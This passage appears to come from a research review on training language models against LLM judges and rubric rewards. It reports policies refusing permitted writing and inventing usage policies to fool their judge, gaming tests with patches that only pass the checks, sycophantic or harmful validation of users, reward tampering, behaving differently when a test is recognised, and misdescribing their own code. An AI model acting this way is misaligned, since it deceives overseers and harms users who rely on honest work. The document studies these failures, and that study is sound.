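where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is the judge's verdict on it, 1 or 0. A negative weight marks something undesirable, so the policy earns credit for avoiding it. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to stating the correct dose, 2 to naming a side effect and −1 to recommending an unnecessary test. A response that states the dose, omits the side effect and recommends no test earns (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or 0.67. In the researchers' own data all weights were positive, so the extension made no difference.

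In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. On medical responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. The reference score counted a criterion as satisfied only if all three panel models accepted it.

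The researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 response-criterion pairs in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Since the panel agreed with the experts no more closely than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, its main advantage as an evaluator was that the policy had not trained against it.

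Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's responses to 300 test prompts with those from the previous check to see what it was learning. They took the criteria that the training judge had previously rejected and now accepted, and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Newly credited criteria rejected by the whole panel |
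|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Training does not explain all of these percentages. Verdicts that change between two checks are more likely than others to be borderline or mistaken, so some rejections would occur even if the policy did not change. The increase under GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence of an effect from training. When the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

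HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, followed the same pattern. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The final gain with GPT-4o-mini was therefore 62% of the gain with GPT-OSS-120B. Because this task has no outcome check, neither gain can be compared with what outcome training would have produced.

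The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of failure. An example of a criterion is "warns that the drug can damage the liver and recommends a blood test".

- **Partial credit (36%):** the response contains the warning but no blood test, and the judge accepts it anyway.
- **Reading between the lines (35%):** the response recommends "regular monitoring", and the judge infers the blood test from it.
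- **Loose matching (29%):** the response discusses side effects in general, and the judge accepts the topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. A language model classified the errors, so the exact percentages matter less than the similarity.

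Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with a different policy and evaluator. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score the policy every 20 steps. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions from many fields, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the length limit.

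Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the evaluator would move a whole curve up or down, but could not explain why one curve falls while the other rises. An evaluator whose errors change as the policy changes could still distort the result, so they also examined the responses themselves.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge that applied every criterion perfectly could still reward a bad response if the rubric omitted something important. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained and untrained policies twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They used the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, where judging errors were less common. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

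The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table shows the average ratings before and after training.

| Quality | Medical test prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
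| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or bore its reader. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

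HealthBench has a more balanced rubric, with 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria. On its prompts, the policy's responses grew less and the overall rating dropped much less. This fits the explanation, although the researchers did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics to test it.

The instructions for the comparison without a rubric probably exaggerated the decline. They told evaluators to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also tied the rating for factual correctness to the number of false claims, so a response that doubles in length can lose points even if each claim is as reliable as before. Responses that satisfied more presence criteria did contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher. The trained policy may therefore have become wordier without becoming less accurate per claim. Whether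 that makes its responses worse depends on the reader, and no patients or physicians took part in this comparison.

A better judge also reduced this problem but did not remove it. With GPT-5.4 as the only evaluator, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 points after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

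Improving the rubric is the more direct fix. In *ClinAlign* (2026), policies trained on rubrics that physicians had edited outscored policies trained on the machine-written drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. The researchers credit the edits with removing vague criteria that a policy could exploit. Gunjal and colleagues had found no advantage for human-written rubrics over those that a model wrote from a reference answer, so experts may be more useful correcting drafts than writing rubrics from scratch. *ClinAlign* also describes a way to make expert time go further, by having a model generate rubrics from a set of general medical principles. These rubrics did about as well as the edited ones on the same 7,034 questions.

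### When the evaluator falls for the same trick

Unlike the stronger evaluators in the studies described so far, the one used by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale did not detect that something had gone wrong. Their setup resembles the one Gao and colleagues used for reward models. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold standard and scored about 164,000 responses to general user requests. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges of several sizes on those scores, used the judges to train three policies, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

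Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Every policy trained with a judge that scored directly ended in severe reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. Most of these policies reached the highest possible score from their own judge while their gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

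The results for the reasoning judges looked much better. The table shows how closely the trained judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold score of policies trained with them changed.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
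| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |

Agreement on the test set again did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest did not appear to.

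The gold score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers found out why by reading the outputs of the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbid writing text. It then wrote a line that appeared to end the response, followed by a remark that the response had correctly refused and offered alternatives, and then an invented usage policy banning essays, personal development plans and advice on habits. In its written assessment, GPT-OSS-120B treated the ban as real and called the refusal correct.

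The policy used this strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. They had seen similar tricks in a preliminary study and had written rules against them into the judge's instructions. Several further revisions to the instructions, including some aimed at this strategy, also failed to make GPT-OSS-120B detect it.

Only judges that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning led to the high gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective judge needs access to this reasoning. They did not test a less favorable explanation, that a judge that reasons like the evaluator may also share its weaknesses and be fooled by the same outputs. In the notation above, B_train and B_eval would then grow together, and the gap between the scores would stay small.

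This result also matters for the Scale AI experiments, where GPT-OSS-120B was the stronger training judge and seemed to resist exploitation. Those runs lasted about 475 steps, fewer than Liu and colleagues' policies needed to learn the trick. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the Scale AI runs used a learning rate about four times as high and graded responses against detailed rubrics. Still, a stable rate of wrong credit over one training run does not show that the rate would stay stable over a longer one.

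### What a benchmark score means when a judge awards it

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's response with a baseline model's. The benchmark differed from the training setup in its prompts, its judge (GPT-4.1) and its use of comparisons instead of scores. On the creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy to the baseline, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time. The Llama policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write, scored just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%. The policies based on the two Qwen models did not do as well with the trick.

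Liu and colleagues then trained the Llama model with a judge that compared pairs of responses, as Arena-Hard does. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request and meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as the user's own, so the other response seemed to leave part of the task undone.

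This benchmark was an independent test only if its judge made different mistakes from the judge used in training. A developer could easily have overlooked this, since almost everything else about the benchmark differed from training. If a model has trained against a judge, a high score shows that a judge preferred its responses but is weak evidence of their quality. Reading a handful of outputs would have exposed this policy at once, but reading will not catch subtler tricks, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators read every output and still missed many errors.

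Judges can prefer worse answers even when no policy has been trained to exploit them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked judges to compare sections of published academic papers with versions written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and how the judge was set up. The study assumes that the expert's original is better, which will not hold for every section. If it usually holds, training on these verdicts would push a policy away from expert writing, and a similar judge would score the change as an improvement.

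### Biases added on purpose

In all these studies, researchers had to infer a judge's biases from the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues at Tsinghua University built an environment called CHERRL in which they knew the bias in advance. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric, and a second copy checked whether the response contained a particular feature. The reward was

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

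where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α, set to 0.5, is the size of the bonus. The "unbiased" score still contains whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B has, but the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the added one.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with four kinds of added bias in each, making eight runs in total. They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which the gap between the scores had crossed one threshold and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature had crossed another. To avoid relying on one pair of thresholds, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

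| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes and a warm closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | The word "empower" and its relatives | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | A three-part structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Praise for the response itself | 0.57 | Step 460 |
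| Instructions | Praise for the response itself | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | A prescribed structure | – | Not exploited |
| Instructions | Good wishes and a warm closing | – | Not exploited |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good response (one with an unbiased score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in a weaker one. A ratio of 1 means no association. If 20% of good responses and 10% of weaker ones contain the feature, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25.

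Within each task, the policy found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. The order in which it found them stayed the same when the Tsinghua researchers changed α to 0.3 or 1.0. When a feature often occurs in good responses, training reinforces it along with the good work, even before the bonus has much effect. If it occurs mainly in weaker responses, the rubric score counteracts the bonus. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic, where rare triggers could spread if they tended to accompany correct solutions.

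Six runs are little evidence for a general rule, and even the features with the highest ratios were roughly neutral, since those ratios were very close to 1. How often the policy initially writes a feature, which is part of what Lyu and colleagues call exposure, also matters. They suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover during the run.

Once a policy had found a bias, the feature it favored generally spread quickly through the policy's responses. The share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every exploited case except the three-part structure. Qwen3-4B produced that structure in only 66% of attempts even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

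A bias that the policy takes longer to exploit can do more harm. The untrained model scored 42.8% on HealthBench, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4%. With the bonus for warm closings, which the policy learned to exploit first, the score was 43.2%. With the bonus for self-praise, which it learned to exploit almost 400 steps later, the score was 36.1%. A trial run of 400 steps would have missed the most damaging bias.

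The instruction-following runs also allow a rare direct comparison of a judge-scored benchmark with one scored by fixed programs. On IFBench, where programs check whether a response follows the instructions, the score fell from 31.7% to 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus and rose to 33.3% after training without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, which is scored by a judge, the self-praising policy did better, scoring 10.5 against 8.5 for the other policy.

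### How much of the improvement is real

Rubric training still improved models in several of these experiments. Training with GPT-OSS-120B added about 10 points on HealthBench, and CHERRL's run without an added bias gained 4.6. Even the policy that exploited GPT-4o-mini finished 6 points above its starting level. The reference panel's score for that policy's medical responses also rose, from 24.6% to a peak of 37.9%, and was still 36.0% at step 450.

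*Cura 1T* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 50.3% to 66.2% on HealthBench Professional, for a medical model based on Kimi K2.6 after rubric-based tuning and further training. The developers discarded one intermediate version. Its average had risen to 60.1%, but its score had dropped by 25 points on a subset of prompts where its responses had become worse. A model's average can therefore improve even though it would give some patients much worse advice. The next version, trained on data without chart-template boilerplate, reached 63.4%.

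All of these scores come from judges applying rubrics, and the results can change when the rubric is removed. On the HealthBench prompts in the Scale AI study, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B gained about 10 points by the physicians' criteria, but the same panel that preferred it with a rubric rated it slightly lower overall without one. The responses now cover more of the points on the physicians' list, which is a real gain in completeness, but it is less clear that a physician would prefer them as a whole.

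Human evaluations are better evidence, and two studies outside medicine include them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Language models extracted research goals and ten criteria for each from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model judged the plans. The plans became much longer in early experiments, so the researchers limited the length of the final plan and penalized any excess. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the criteria.

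Training can thus improve a model by experts' standards even when the judge is no stronger than the model was at the start, if the judge has a rubric drawn from work that people have already completed. But the experts judged whether a plan looked sound. Nobody carried out the experiments, so the study does not show whether the preferred plans would have produced better research.

For fiction, readers' opinions are closer to the outcome that matters. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rubric had 16 main dimensions, including a penalty for overwrought language that the researchers added after earlier models drifted into purple prose. In a blind comparison, readers preferred the trained model to the original and found it about as good as a Qwen3.5 model three times its size.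 The judge accounts for only part of this improvement, because the researchers also put a human-written story into each group of outputs during training.

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that had supplied the reward, also ranked the models after training. On prompts like those used in training, it gave the trained model an Elo rating of 1419 and the larger model 1285. On the usual Elo scale, a difference of 134 points means that the judge would prefer the trained model's story in about 68% of comparisons, whereas human readers saw little difference between the two. The trained model did improve on the original, but the judge's ratings overstated the improvement.

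## Whether learning to please a judge changes behaviour elsewhere

The losses described so far, from persuasive wrong answers to invented usage policies, occurred on the kinds of task covered in training. A developer could limit the damage by not using the model for those tasks. That would not help if learning to win a judge's approval also made the model more deceptive, or more eager to please, in general. Few studies have examined this directly by training a model against a judge and then testing it on something else. Much of the evidence for a wider effect comes from models that exploited programs rather than judges.

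### Separate habits or a general aim

A policy can learn different things from being rewarded for the same output. Suppose a policy earns a high reward by telling a user that a bad plan is good. It may have learned only to praise plans, or it may have learned to work out what the evaluator wants and supply it. The training curve won't show a developer which it learned, because the reward is the same either way. Learning only to praise plans will not change how the policy writes programs, but if it has learned to satisfy evaluators, it might also hide a bug from a reviewer.

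Kenton and colleagues worry about the second possibility. In their example, a coding agent finds that it can modify the unit tests that determine its reward. If such tricks succeed often enough, they argue, the agent could start to act as if the ends justify the means. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Kenton and colleagues give preventing this as their main reason for training with debate. Their mathematics experiments did not test this prediction.

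Other people doubt that training produces anything so unified. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one side describes miscellaneous habits that were presumably rewarded in training but don't amount to seeking reward or any other goal. The other side replies that this view is empirically wrong and predicts behaviour less well with each new model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalizable. How far it spreads may depend on the behaviour and the training setup.

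### Agreeing with people who asked for honesty

The most direct evidence comes from models trained to comfort people. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used a training environment called RLVER, where a language model plays a user with a personal problem. The simulated user's emotional reaction is the reward. Each simulated user has a goal hidden from the model being trained, and 24.6% of these users want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied this share between 0% and 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on each mixture.

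They then gave the policies 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the poster for half of the posts. This test differed from the training, which used longer conversations in Chinese with simulated users. Two judges from different model families recorded whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning it said they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two people also labelled 150 replies. Where they agreed with each other, each judge matched them at least 96% of the time.

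The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seeking users, the rate was between 34% and 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of such users in the training mix raised the rate by 3.1 points as measured by one judge and 4.4 points as measured by the other.

Some versions of the posts ended with a request for honesty, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", but this made little difference. In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seeking users, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by an average of 11.1 points when they asked for honesty and 12.7 points when they made no request. The increases were 15.0 and 16.0 points when scored by the second judge. After learning to reassure people who wanted reassurance, the policy also reassured people who had asked for honesty.

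It could still tell who was at fault about as well as before. Zhang and colleagues showed this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two groups from the willingness to say yes to either. Let H be the share of blameless posters that the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model treats the two groups more differently, and a lower c means that it endorses everyone more readily. The untrained model had H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Going from no validation-seeking users to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Starting from the untrained model, these changes correspond to endorsing about 79% of the blameless posters and 50% of those at fault.

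The policy applied one standard to everybody because users' opening messages were a poor guide to their goals, and because it seldom challenged anyone in training. GRPO therefore rarely had a challenging reply to compare with an agreeable one. Even among training users who wanted help with reflection or analysis, the share the policy endorsed rose from 71% to 92%.

A simulated user's feelings are an unusual reward, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a more conventional judge. It rated the whole conversation from 1 to 10 without access to the user's private goal or emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, endorsement was 13.1 points higher in policies trained with 50% validation-seeking users than in policies trained with none, compared with a 17.4-point difference when the emotion score was the reward. The judge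 still had access to the users' reactions, so their wish for validation probably influenced its ratings. When no users wanted validation, training on these ratings left endorsement almost unchanged.

The effect did not extend to every kind of agreement. The trained Qwen policies endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more often than the untrained model did, but they stayed within about 4 points of it on most parts of SycophancyEval, a standard test of whether models give in to users' views. A developer who relied on that test would have missed the change in how the policies judged personal conflicts.

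Zhang and colleagues also examined six published models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six models endorsed them more often than their base models did, according to both judges. These models differ from their base models in several ways, so the comparison can't show that the reward caused the difference. The researchers had predicted the effect for two of the six, and only one of those two clearly showed it. In their own experiments, Llama-3.1-8B also became more agreeable, by 18 to 22 points, but one Llama run without validation-seeking users also rose by 6 points. Nobody has yet repeated the controlled experiment with real users.

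### When a policy can tell whom to please

The outcome was different when Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training. The policy then endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training. When posters asked for honesty, it still endorsed them slightly more often, by about 3 percentage points.

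Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied this selective behaviour in 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted how satisfied a user would be. Half of the simulated users were easy to please with harmful replies, for example because they wanted an excuse to drink, and the other half preferred sensible advice. In one example, a trained model replied "Go for it!" to an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin, but offered a cautious new parent healthier ways to cope.

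GPT-4.1-mini, which had not supplied the rewards, scored the harmfulness of the replies. The researchers measured selective harm as

harm gap = (harm score for easily pleased users) − (harm score for other users)

and took the largest gap during training. The table shows its rank correlation with model size. A positive value means that larger models exploited the easily pleased users more.

| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Clue to which users are easily pleased | Correlation with size |
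|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem, such as substance abuse | Traits stated in the prompt | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | Encouraging a harmful act the user hasn't tried before | Writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Taking the user's side | Writing style | +0.72 |

To find out why the two advice settings gave opposite results, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general chatbot step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation, but the results came close to the therapy chatbot's only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerabilities and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing subtle signs that a user wants approval.

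Models did not need to give harmful replies to earn a high reward. Asking the user a question also raised the reward in both advice settings. Several larger models earned high rewards from the therapy users with fairly harmless replies, probably because of their earlier safety training. Chat models of about 7 billion parameters showed little or no harmful exploitation, but two models of that size without instruction tuning developed harm gaps comparable to those of the smallest chat models.

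Training reinforces only replies a model already writes, so safety training protects the model by making harmful replies rare. But this protection can fail late in training, as it did for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Its harmful behaviour did not increase during the first half of training on the therapy task, then rose sharply and exceeded that of the two smaller Qwen models. Sampling the models' replies before training did not reveal which models would become harmful.

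All of this happened in the settings where the policies trained, so it isn't evidence that the harm spreads to other tasks. But a policy that exploits a recognizable group of users can still behave well towards others, so a test with only cautious users could miss the harm. The models were small and the users were simulated, and the researchers warn against concluding that larger models can safely replace human therapists.

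### Evidence from hacked programs

Researchers have found much broader effects in models that learned to exploit programmatic checks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that reward hacking in coding environments led to misbehaviour on safety tests and realistic agent tasks, according to the summary by Eshuijs and colleagues. Remedies that worked included more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

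Eshuijs and colleagues also cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained models on hacks that were easy to find. The models then tampered with their own rewards without being trained to, and standard safety training did not prevent this.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a weaker effect. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that hacked its rewards and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in programming. Both scored 0% on the main test for misalignment. The researchers still concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour, and went on to test the models for deception. A feature that they associate with a toxic persona was more active in the GPT-4o version than in a comparison model, even on the test where its answers seemed harmless. A model can therefore change internally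 without the change showing up in a test of its answers, though a more active feature is not itself harmful behaviour.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o also learned differently from a policy trained on a judge's verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples, which may contain behaviour it would almost never produce by itself. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that this bypasses the protection from earlier safety training. Such an experiment can show what a model learns from a given set of hacks but may overstate what would happen in reinforcement learning.

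These results apply to judges only by analogy. An agent that rewrites its tests is doing something its developer obviously doesn't want. A model that adds headings or a warm closing because they raise the judge's score breaks no comparable rule, and it may have less to generalize. Arguing for a wrong answer, or inventing a policy to justify a refusal, is closer to the coding case. If the kind of hack matters, the side effects of training against a judge could differ widely depending on which of the judge's errors the model learns to exploit. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model, some with a judge and others with an answer key, and comparing their honesty on unrelated tasks.

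### Tests that a model can recognize

Current models often have low cheating rates on tests of reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other developers were above 10%. These rates don't show whether a model learned to cheat from judges, programmatic checks or something else, but they make it unlikely that reward-based training always leaves a strong general tendency to cheat.

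Low rates are less reassuring if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one obvious trap, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

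In some other attempts, Fable 5.2 described its own work inaccurately. The numbers in its description differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to change what the solution did. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly marked honest solutions as cheating. A judge that relied on the model's description could have wrongly accepted these solutions.

Anthropic has measured how often recognizing a test affects what its models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that investigators with access to Mythos 5.2's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a low rate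 of misbehaviour in the audit is hard to interpret.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to report such behaviour itself. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, a confession, about what it actually did. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so admitting to a hack raises that reward instead of lowering it. If a model has learned a general aim of satisfying evaluators, this training would direct that aim towards honesty. The method depends on an evaluator that can tell a true confession from a false one, and a model that can persuade a judge that a wrong answer is right might also persuade it that nothing went wrong.

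## What real outcome checks get wrong, and what judges add

The comparisons between judges and outcome checks mostly assumed the answer key or test suite was correct. Yue and Vance's results on NQ-open show the risk, since training with a poor answer key made one policy slightly worse. If a check is poor enough, a developer may lose little by replacing it with a judge, depending on which mistakes the check makes and whether the policy learns to exploit them.

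### Errors in answer keys and test suites

Answer checkers reject some correct answers, and how many depends on the subject and the software settings. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. Of 226,000 answers that rules had rejected, 38.5% were correct. In another audit covered by their survey, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The most tolerant configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest accepted 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library gave different results for half of the rewrites.

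Some checkers also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Reference solutions can contain errors too, as about 11% of them do in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they catch only the mistakes their tests trigger. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%.

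In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for such mistakes in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a reported issue in real software. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and had it try to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently. One such patch set the required security variables only for the file names that appear in the test.

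| Attacking model | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where the difference affects a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the developers' fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. The last row is closest to training, where a policy wouldn't see the fix. Gupta and Joshi's figure of 28.5% for these tasks comes from an earlier version of the audit. Rajan has since found that three of the supposed exploits were the correct fix.

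An attacker that looks for loopholes finds more of them than ordinary attempts do. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and that other researchers had then used to train an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.3% in a newer data set from Nvidia. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model was stricter about the first data set. Still, the verdicts suggest that the tests mostly reward correct work, even though a determined attacker can often beat them.

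Test suites can also reject correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Adding tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Anyone who adds tests therefore has to run each one on a solution known to be correct.

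Even proof checkers have gaps. One of them, Lean, verifies that a mathematical proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Rajan found a case in which a benchmark accepted a proof that switched off Lean's central check.

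### When training exploits a weak check

A weak check does not necessarily produce a worse model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with five random seeds.

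After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the copy trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 points worse on held-out problems graded with the larger set of tests, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that the larger set would have rejected was at its long-run level almost from the start and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

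The weak tests did reward real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of quirks in the tests. But the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved these mistakes without teaching the model to make more of them. Two other small models gave similar results.

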